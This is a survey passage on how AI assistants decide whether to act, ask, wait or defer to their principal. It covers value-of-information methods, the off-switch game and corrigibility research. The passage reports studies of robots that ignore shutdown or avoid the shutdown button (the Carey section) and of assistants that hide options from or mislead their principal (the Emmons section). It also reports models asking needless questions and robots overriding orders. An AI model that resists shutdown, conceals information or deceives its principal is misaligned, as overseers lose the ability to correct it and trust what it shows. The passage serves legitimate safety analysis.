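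In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. They gave the agent a fixed set of questions and actions to choose from. In one test, the agent identified an animal or diagnosed a disease by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct animal guess was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, with the same penalty per question. Because a correct diagnosis was worth more, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

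They compared their method with confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions, trying nine settings and keeping the best. The table shows the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
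| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

It is impressive that an untuned method beat the best of nine threshold settings at the three lower question costs. The best threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the cost of a question rose, so a designer who fixed it in advance would have lost more. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but the designer still has to supply the cost of a question and the value of a right answer.

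The method lost at the two highest costs. An agent with correct probabilities can't expect to do worse than one that asks nothing, because it can stop before the first question. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the method overestimated the value of the answers. Choosing the best-looking of several questions encourages this error, just as choosing the best-looking of several interventions does. The models' probabilities were also less well calibrated for the diseases than for the animals, and a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as identifying an animal.

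*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system called REVOIR, in which the model itself proposes the possible goals and the questions. The paper compares REVOIR with methods that aim only to reduce uncertainty. In one test, simulated users asked ambiguous questions and another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B when its answer ended the conversation.

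| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, long messages allowed | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, long messages allowed | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |

REVOIR needed far fewer questions than the information-gain method, which shared most of its design. The differences in correctness were small, but there was little room for improvement, since a model that had the right answer and only had to put it in its own words scored 0.619. The majority vote scored highest, but it used more computation and did not estimate the value of information.

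The researchers then let users correct a wrong answer, so a user's reaction to an action also showed what she meant. REVOIR took this into account and asked fewer questions. At one setting, it reached a correctness of 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections combined, while the entropy threshold needed 12 and scored lower. An assistant should ask before sending a refusal but needn't ask before opening a calendar window that the principal can close in a second.

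In a second test, on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. This advantage seems to have come from examples of other users' preferences in REVOIR's prompt. Without them, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

Both systems look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose an assistant can book a table only if it knows both the day and the number of guests. The booking is worth 10 points and each question subtracts 1. Neither answer is useful alone, so the assistant calculates that each question is worth nothing and never asks, although asking both and booking the table would be worth 8.

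### When the answer is free and reliable

The *off-switch game* is a simple model in which a robot can ask for permission at no cost and always gets the right answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, designed it to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot has an action in mind that would benefit the person by *U*, which may be negative. The robot doesn't know *U*, but wants it to be as high as possible. It has three options:

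- act at once, bypassing the person, for an expected value of E[*U*];
- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive, which yields *U*, and stops it when *U* is negative, which yields 0. Proposing the action therefore yields max(*U*, 0).

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U*, so its average is at least the average of *U*. It is also never below 0, so its average can't be either. Putting the two together gives

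$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

Proposing is therefore never worse than the better of acting and switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that could show the principal its refusal and wait for a yes or no.

| Probability of declining | Send at once | Do nothing | Propose and wait |
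|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −12.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0.90 | +0.80 | 0 | +3.60 |
| 0.99 | +3.68 | 0 | +3.96 |

The advantage of proposing shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, but it disappears only at complete certainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the parallel with the standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove the general version, in which the assistant can choose among many actions after hearing the answer. Each action's expected value is a linear function of the posterior, so the value of the best action is convex. The posterior averages to the prior over the possible answers, so by Jensen's inequality the assistant expects to do at least as well by hearing the answer before it chooses. The theorem requires the assistant to be able to change its action, because her answer would be worth nothing if it would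 send the refusal whatever she said.

The result for the off-switch game depends on several assumptions, one of which is that asking doesn't reduce the principal's payoff. If answering yes or no reduces it by 0.5, proposing at a probability of 0.99 is worth 3.46, and the assistant does better by sending the refusal at once.

The person must also choose well. Suppose the principal presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever she wants. At 0.90, the assistant should still propose the refusal, although doing so is now worth 2.96 instead of 3.60. Above about 0.984, it expects to lose more from her slips than from its own mistakes, so it should send the refusal without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the child is a poor judge, so the car has no reason to offer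 the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot with no uncertainty should never defer, and an uncertain one should defer only under some conditions.

The original model also assumes that the person knows the utility of the action and only the robot is unsure, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). But an email assistant may have read a message that its principal hasn't opened, so she may approve a refusal that she would have stopped if she had read the message. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyse cases like this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that letting the person and the AI communicate more never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can lead an optimal AI to defer less often than it would with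 none.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two other weaknesses. A robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A robot with a wrong model of the person may not defer at all.

### Suggestions the principal can reject

A suggestion combines an action with a question. Suppose the assistant drafts the refusal but leaves the principal to send it. Reading the draft subtracts 0.2 from its value, so it is worth 3.8 if she wants to decline and −0.2 if she doesn't. Drafting is better than doing nothing if the chance that she wants to decline is above 5%, while sending the refusal outright requires a chance above 87.5%. Drafting is also better than asking, which subtracts 0.5, when that chance is above about 83%, because she can approve a draft faster than she can answer a question.

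This assumes that she reads the draft before sending it. If she sends one unwanted draft in twenty without reading it, the draft's value when she doesn't want to decline falls from −0.2 to −1.6, and the break-even probability rises from 5% to about 30%.

The assistant also has to consider what the user will do if she rejects its suggestion. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two steps. At the first step, going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and going right leads to the second. There, going right earns 1 and going left loses 1. A user on her own goes left at the first step and gets 0.5. If she reached the second step, she would pick at random.

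The best route is right and then right again, so an assistant that knows only the task suggests going right both times. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, the expected reward is

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

This is better than the 0.5 she gets alone only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.3 it is 0.44. The first suggestion leads her away from a safe reward, and then she probably ignores the second, which she needs to follow to avoid the loss. An assistant that expects her to ignore the second suggestion should let her go left.

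Since the assistant doesn't know α, Dieckow and Murena built a *belief assistant* that learns it. It starts with a range of possibilities for α and for how the user behaves when she ignores advice, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of her actions. It then samples several possible users from the posterior, works out the best advice for each, and draws its suggestion from the results.

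A user who takes a suggested action might have taken it anyway, so her choice is weaker evidence that she listens to suggestions than it may appear. Suppose α, her willingness to listen, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and she would have taken the suggested action 30% of the time without the suggestion. If she takes it, the probability that α is 0.8 rises from 50% to 66%. If she does something else, it falls to 20%. Counting every matching action as an accepted suggestion will therefore overestimate α. Dieckow and Murena found that overestimating α did the most damage in their simulations.

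When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the belief assistant did much better than one that always recommended the best action for the task, and about as well as one that knew the user's parameters from the start. In another test, users became less willing to listen over time and the assistant could stay silent. It saved its suggestions for when they mattered most, much like the assistant in Steyvers and Mayer's model. All of these tests used simulated users in a small grid world, so they show that the method can work when people behave roughly as the model assumes, but not whether people actually behave that way.

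### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting can provide evidence without interrupting the principal, but help usually loses value in the meantime. Suppose she has typed "Unfortunately" and the probability that she wants to decline is 72%. If she does, there is an 80% chance that she will write "I can't come" in the next few seconds. If she doesn't, she will never write it. But by then she will have written half the refusal, so sending it for her will be worth 2 instead of 4, while the calendar will be as useful as before.

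If the assistant waits, it has a 0.72 × 0.8 = 57.6% chance of seeing those words and sending the refusal, which contributes 0.576 × 2 = 1.15. Otherwise it opens the calendar, which contributes 0.28 × 1.8 − 0.144 × 0.2 = 0.48. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.63.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Open the calendar now | 0.36 |
| Wait for the next words | 1.63 |
| Ask now, if an answer costs 0.5 | 2.88 |
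| Ask now, if an answer costs 2 | 1.38 |

Waiting is better than acting at once. It is also better than asking if the burden of answering is more than about 1.76 for the principal, so an assistant should watch a busy principal for longer before asking her anything. If she has opened the invitation and typed nothing, waiting may provide no evidence, and the assistant should ask sooner.

Delay can also make an intervention less disruptive. Horvitz measured how long users looked at a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. This time increased with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. It could also learn an individual user's timing from how they handled their email.

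### Questions nobody needed

The value-of-information rule assumes that an agent's questions depend on its uncertainty. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found that some language models' questions mostly don't. They gave five models short commands, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, along with a list of three items. When only one item matched, the models should have acted without asking, but four of them asked a question in 84% to 90% of these cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

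The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read from each model's internal activations whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model was about to ask. In the four models that asked most, the activations usually represented the request as clear even when the model went on to ask. In the two models where the researchers tried changing the part that represented ambiguity, this removed at most one of 74 needless questions in one and none of 76 in the other. Changing the part that predicted asking turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into direct actions, depending on the model.

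Better estimates of ambiguity would probably not help those four models, because their decision to ask doesn't depend on those estimates. Phi-4, however, tended to ask needless questions when its activations represented the request as less clear, so better estimates might lead it to ask fewer.

Telling a model not to ask unnecessary questions didn't work either. In three runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the instruction slightly increased the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in. Changing the model's activations only when the probes showed that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question cut its total failures by 74% to 83%, but also removed a few questions it should have asked.

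These findings don't show how common the problem is, because Zavattari and colleagues screened thirteen model families and kept only those that sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted directly. The five that qualified have 2 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Other models ask too little. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the option of asking, it asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers got worse. The extra reasoning seemed to go into composing an answer rather than working out whether the request was clear.

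### Why the source of uncertainty matters

An and colleagues would use the source of the uncertainty to decide whether the assistant should ask or wait, as well as whether it should act or suggest, as described earlier. Suppose a home assistant puts a 70% probability on its user wanting the blinds closed this afternoon. If it has never observed her and the 70% comes from other people's habits, it can ask whether she usually wants them closed when the sun reaches her desk. If it has a year of records in which she closed them on seven afternoons in ten with no visible pattern, the records already show what she usually does. It could ask about today, but it would have to ask again tomorrow.

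The value of information from asking depends on how long the answer applies. Suppose asking loses 0.5 units of value, and knowing what she wants gains 0.2 per afternoon over guessing. An answer about her general preference makes up for the loss by the third afternoon, but one that applies only to today gains too little to do so. An and colleagues suggest that when preferences really do vary, the assistant should choose an option that is easy to reverse, or rotate among acceptable ones, and ask only when the consequences are substantial. If the uncertainty comes from a briefly unreliable sensor, they suggest waiting for another reading.

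They haven't tested the proposal, and it requires the assistant to distinguish a lack of data from real variability, which is hard early on. If the user has closed the blinds on seven of ten afternoons, she may be choosing at random, or she may close them whenever she has a video call, which the assistant can't see. In the second case, the answer to one well-chosen question ("Are you working on the screen?") would explain most of the variation.

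## Where the expected-value rule fails

Asking and waiting protect the principal only if the assistant gives some weight to the chance that it is wrong. The expected-value rule takes its goals, probabilities, payoffs and options as given, and a mistake in any of them can produce a bad intervention that looks good to the assistant. The confidence-threshold rule avoids a few of these failures but shares most of them.

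### The true goal is missing

A goal missing from the assistant's list can distort the posterior far more than it did in the earlier example of sending a colleague. Suppose the principal again wants to send a colleague to the meeting in her place, and the list omits that goal. The assistant gives declining a probability of 50%, postponing 30% and accepting 20%. The principal then adds the colleague's address to her reply, which 4% of people who want to decline would do, and 0.2% of people with either of the other goals. This is unlikely under every listed goal, but it is twenty times as likely under declining as under the other two, so the probability of declining rises to 0.02 / 0.021, or 95%. Under either rule, the assistant sends a refusal and gives up the place the principal wanted to give her colleague.

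Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm whose model included only two goals. They moved the arm along the best path to a third goal. The estimated probability of one of the modeled goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot that based its level of control on that probability would have taken all control from the user. Averaging over goals doesn't prevent this when one goal has all the probability. A robot that based its level of control on distance to the modeled goals also failed, because the path passed close to one of them.

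They propose measuring how well each goal explains the user's input, instead of only which explains it best. The robot estimates β, the reliability with which the user picks low-cost actions, separately for each goal. Leaving out a small term for the prior, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\text{cost of the user's path} - \text{cost of the best path to } g)}$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far, *k* is the number of dimensions of movement, and the user's path includes the best way of finishing from the current position. The user keeps a share of control equal to 1/β̂ for the most probable goal, or all of it if β̂ is below 1. After 10 steps in two dimensions, an excess cost of 2 gives a β̂ of 5, and the robot takes 80% of the control. An excess cost of 40 gives 0.25, and the robot takes none. In the test with the unknown goal, β̂ stayed low for both known goals and the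 user kept full control. The robot can then ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows that this test can fail to detect when a person's goal is missing from the robot's model. Participants guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a preference that the model lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that nothing in its model explained the movements. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which was in the model, and from one such path the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.

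The test can also raise false alarms. People trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the model's best path went straight down. As a result, a single demonstration looked poorly explained even though the robot's model included the preference behind it. Twelve demonstrations together gave a clearer answer, but an assistant deciding about one email has much less evidence. A clumsy user will also produce a low β̂ for her true goal, so the robot may withdraw help from the people who need it most.

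Even so, the test helped in a study where 12 people corrected a robot by hand. When a correction concerned something missing from the model, the robot that estimated β came closer to the desired behaviour than one that assumed a fixed value (p = 0.001). The difference was not significant when the model was complete.

Another remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "she wants something else", but nobody knows how a person with an unspecified goal behaves. Suppose the designer gives the catch-all a prior of 10% and assumes that such a person is equally likely to do any of 50 things next, each with a probability of 2%. Adding the colleague's address then counts slightly against the catch-all, because someone who wants to decline would add it with a probability of 4%. The probability of the catch-all falls to 9.6%, and that of declining ends at 86%.

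The designer also has to invent a payoff for sending a refusal when the principal wants something else. If the loss is 20, sending has an expected value of +0.3, and if it is 28, −0.4. A threshold assistant with τ = 0.8 sends the refusal in both cases. The catch-all works well only if its likelihoods are roughly right. If the designer had guessed that 30% of people with some other goal would add an address, the catch-all's probability would have risen to 61%, enough to stop both assistants.

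### The payoffs are wrong

Suppose the average loss from a wrong refusal is 56, twice the designer's estimate of 28. The break-even probability is then 56 / 60, or 0.933, instead of 0.875. At *p* = 0.9, the assistant refuses because it calculates an expected value of +0.8, but the true expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 56 = −2.

Doubling the loss moves the threshold by less than six percentage points, so the error changes few decisions, but it can cause large losses in those it does change. If the assistant uses 28 when the loss is 56, it can lose up to 3.5 per decision. If it uses 56 when the loss is 28, it fails to refuse in some cases where refusing would gain up to 1.9. A designer who considers the two figures equally likely should use their average, 42, which gives a threshold of 0.913. This works as long as the uncertainty about the loss is unrelated to the uncertainty about the goal.

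The confidence-threshold rule contains the same error, though less visibly. A τ of 0.9 implies that the harm is nine times the benefit, but here it is fourteen times. A fixed τ does have one advantage when a language model estimates the payoffs afresh for every message, because one wild estimate can't change τ. Under the expected-value rule, that estimate can trigger an intervention, especially when the assistant picks the best-looking of many options.

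The expected-value rule can also fail when the payoffs omit something the principal cares about. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. The problem arises when what the account includes and what it omits compete for the same resources. An assistant that counts the hours its principal saves, but not her colleagues' goodwill, can keep declining meetings to save more hours until no goodwill is left.

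Hadfield-Menell identifies two theoretical remedies: letting the principal revise the incentives over time, and penalising the system for large impacts. A threshold assistant with a short list of actions has fewer ways to exploit the gap, but if the designer chose those actions for the hours they save, it will still decline the same meetings.

### Remote goals with extreme stakes

Suppose an email arrives while the principal is giving a talk. There is a 0.001 probability that it reports an emergency at home, in which case interrupting her is worth 10,000 points. Otherwise, interrupting her loses 5 points. The possible emergency adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points to the expected value, and the likely loss subtracts about 5, leaving about +5. An assistant that follows the expected-value rule therefore interrupts her for every such email, even though on average 999 in 1,000 report no emergency.

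The assistant is right if both figures are correct. But the break-even probability is about 0.0005, and a designer can hardly tell 0.001 from 0.0003, which are on either side of it. To rule out a rate of 0.001 at the 95% level, the designer would need about 3,000 comparable emails with no emergencies. The stake is just as hard to check, and the sender of a message can try to inflate both figures by claiming the message is urgent.

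Extreme stakes can also prevent the assistant from giving useful help. If a refusal has a 0.001 probability of losing the principal 10,000, the expected loss is 10. The assistant will therefore never send a refusal, because even a certain success gains only 4.

A designer can limit the influence of such possibilities in three ways:

- cap every gain and loss, for example at 100;
- forbid any action whose chance of a severe loss is too high;
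- consider only goals above some minimum probability, and choose the action with the best worst case among them.

Tang and colleagues propose a limit of the second kind. An action *a* is admissible only if

$$P(\text{loss from } a > H) \le \varepsilon$$

where *H* is the largest acceptable loss and ε is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The table applies each remedy to three decisions. The refusal has the usual payoffs at *p* = 0.95, plus a probability of 0.001 of losing 10,000.

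| | Interrupt the talk | Send the refusal | Open the calendar at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +5.0 | −7.6 | +0.8 |
| No remedy | Act | Hold back | Act |
| Cap of 100 | Hold back | Act | Act |
| At most a 0.0005 chance of losing over 1,000 | Act | Hold back | Act |
| Best worst case over goals of at least 1% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The cap makes the assistant ignore both dangers, so it leaves a possible emergency unreported and sends a refusal that is bad on average. The assistant withholds the most help under the worst-case rule. It won't even open the calendar, because the worst result of opening it is −0.2 and doing nothing guarantees 0. Yet the rule can still allow reckless actions, like the conformal sets described earlier, because it excludes any goal below the minimum probability, however much harm a mistake would do.

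The limit on tail risk gives the same decisions as the plain rule here, but it can also block valuable help. It would block an action that normally gains 50 but has a 0.001 probability of losing 1,100, although the expected value is about +49. It also relies on the same small probabilities that are hard to estimate, and it does not correct for exaggerated benefits. For emergencies, the principal can decide in advance which messages should always reach her. Tang and colleagues treat such mandatory alerts as outside the assistant's discretion, because the assistant cannot choose to withhold them.

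A threshold assistant never acts on a goal with a probability of 0.001, so it won't interrupt the talk in response to a claim, whether exaggerated or true. It will also send the refusal at a probability of 0.95, because it ignores the unlikely disaster.

### Confident, wrong and no longer deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot gains by letting the person decide because its uncertainty about the payoff is accurate, but a robot that is confidently wrong expects no gain from deferring.

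Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this with a person who gives orders and a robot that can follow them or do something else. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from the orders, allowing for occasional mistakes. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns by its own choices:

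$$\Delta = E[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

If the robot's model is correct, the best robot's advantage is never negative, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. This robot acts on the posterior mean of the weights. Because the reward is linear in the weights, acting on the mean leads to the same choices as the expected-value rule. In the reminder example, acting on a mean caused trouble because the loss was convex.

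The result changes if the assistant's model of its principal's preferences is missing a feature. Suppose an assistant can book a meeting at 9, 10 or 11 and considers only whether its principal prefers earlier or later times. Ten o'clock is never the single best choice under either preference. If she asks for 10 because her train arrives at 9:40, the assistant concludes that she made a mistake and books another time. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the greatest possible advantage over the obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones rather than risk leaving out one that matters.

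The simulations and proofs also show a case where a point estimate is safer than the posterior mean. A robot that uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the weights that make the orders most probable, chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. The error multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ranking of the actions doesn't change. The posterior mean also depends on a prior, and the assumed error rate determines how much the orders count relative to the prior, so the same error can change the ranking. This supports using the maximum-likelihood estimate but not a confidence threshold, since the maximum-likelihood robot never checks how sure it is.

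That robot should also follow almost any first order it receives, because the order is usually best under some set of weights. Milli and colleagues use this to test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders (ten in their simulation) and counts how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

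*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot can pass such a test and still ignore orders. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person repeatedly chooses the good one, and the robot's predictions all count as correct, but it carries out the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

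Carey's main example is a game with a risky path worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky path at 2 + 52θ. This is always at least 2, so the faulty robot takes the risky path regardless of its orders. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. That subtracts 2.5 from the game's expected value, which is negative overall because the person can never gain more than 2. Carey then tries several repairs.

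| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a shutdown option | The faulty robot ignores it, and the expected value stays negative |
| Hard-code the robot to shut down when told | The person can achieve +0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the state where the button works | The faulty robot avoids it, and the value is negative again |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | The robot shuts down even when it works properly, for a value of 0 |
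| Pay the robot what it would have earned by continuing | Works if avoiding the button has a small cost for the robot, but fails if it brings a small gain |

A confidence threshold would not keep this robot off the risky path. With τ = 0.8, the robot would wait until it was confident about θ and then take that path for either value.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down appropriately if it can infer the hidden variable with certainty, controls whether it shuts down, knows everything the person observes, and serves someone who never requests an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an email assistant would rarely meet them. Its principal knows about conversations the assistant never heard, and she sometimes requests an unnecessary shutdown by pressing the wrong button.

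Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives deference its own term in the payoffs. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting for the person scores +1 on deference and acting alone scores −1. The task reward stays between −*B* and *B*, and the weight on deference is large enough to outweigh the other four scores combined. Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game, the best policy is then always to wait for the person when waiting is possible.

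Formally, this is still the expected-value rule with different payoffs. It would stop Carey's faulty robot, because a sign error in a bounded task reward can't outweigh deference. A sign error in the deference score itself could still defeat this protection. The protection also limits the assistant's autonomy. An assistant that must always wait can't open a calendar window without approval, even when the principal would find it less trouble to close the window than to be asked.

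### Hiding things from the principal

An assistant that fully shares its principal's goals can still do best by limiting what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the two have the same payoff, each may see only part of the world, and only the principal knows her preferences. An action *interferes* if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff but give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could generate the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse.

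In one example, the principal asks for a list of the available versions of a program, some of which won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones but has no way to tell her, so its best action is to hide them. The table lists the conditions under which Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is or isn't necessary.

| Situation | Does the best assistant have to interfere? |
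|---|---|
| The assistant observes nothing that the principal doesn't | No, if both play optimally |
| The assistant has private information | In some games, even if both play optimally |
| The assistant can send unlimited free messages to the principal | No, if both play optimally |
| The principal simply picks the option she likes best, even if another choice would tell the assistant more | In some games, even if the assistant has no private information or can send messages |
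| Both can send each other unlimited free messages | No, even if she simply picks the option she likes best |
| The principal makes random mistakes, more often when options are close in value | In some games, even if neither has private information |

"No" means that at least one optimal pair of strategies avoids interference, not that all of them do.

The second row is consistent with the principle that having more information never hurts if the principal knows the assistant's whole policy. If she knows that it hides exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. When the principal knows the policy, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. But a real principal seldom knows what her assistant filters out, and may conclude that a missing version doesn't exist.

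The fourth row covers a more troubling case, in which an assistant misleads its principal so that it can choose better for her later. The assistant needs to know whether she prefers machines with graphics processors, but neither machine on offer has one. The assistant makes one machine look as if it has a graphics processor, and her choice reveals her preference.

In the last row, extra information makes the principal's choice harder. Suppose she must choose between two settings, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0. If her choices follow the exponential formula with β = 1, she picks correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she is almost always right when the better setting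 is worth 7, but wrong 27% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average falls to 3.86, so the best assistant withholds the manual.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a principal choosing among five products after the assistant had hidden some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was best to hide. When the principal's choices were almost random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, leaving her only one.

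The threshold rule doesn't prevent an assistant from hiding software versions, because hiding them is the best action even when the assistant is certain of the goal. The rule does avoid the misleading test of her preferences, since it uses only the most probable goal and gives no value to learning about the others. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when a system interferes with what they see and letting them override it. A note such as "three incompatible versions hidden" would tell her about the interference and let her override it if she could click the note to see the versions, though reading such notes also takes time.

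### Good in expectation but not authorised

The meeting example assumed that the principal had authorised all three options. Suppose she has authorised only the calendar. A designer could subtract a penalty of 10 from every unauthorised action. This would prevent refusals, which gain at most 4, but the assistant would still make an unauthorised payment that it values at +15. A larger penalty would raise the expected benefit required, but an exaggerated estimate or a remote possibility with extreme stakes could still exceed it.

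Tang and colleagues argue that authorisation should instead determine which options the assistant can consider:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}} \text{EV}(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}$ is the set of permitted actions, which always includes silence. The assistant still weighs interruptions, questions and losses of privacy against an action's benefits, but it rules out any action it lacks permission to take, however valuable that action seems.

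The assistant keeps its permissions in a ledger, separate from its probabilities. Each entry records what the assistant may act on, which actions it may take, for what purpose and until when. One entry might allow it to decline invitations from outside the company until Friday. Only a verified consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter the ledger, so even if the principal sends ten of the assistant's drafted refusals unedited, the assistant isn't authorised to send the next one itself. It can ask for permission if asking is allowed.

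This bound is stricter than Nayebi's weights, which work only while the task reward stays within *B*. It removes an option, so it works however high the stakes are. But it also prevents the assistant from helping when the principal can't be reached and would certainly have agreed. For example, the assistant couldn't pay a plumber if her kitchen were flooding. She can reduce that loss by granting a narrow emergency permission in advance.

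The bound is only as reliable as the ledger and the program that classifies actions. An assistant that files "accept the meeting" under "edit the calendar" will act without permission while its records look correct. Tang and colleagues present the model as a way to analyse assistants and did not build it as a system, so they don't show how often such errors would occur.

A confidence threshold cannot replace this bound. With τ = 0.8, an assistant that is 99% sure the principal wants to decline sends the refusal whether or not she has authorised it. Under either rule, the assistant therefore needs to check what she has authorised before it compares any options.
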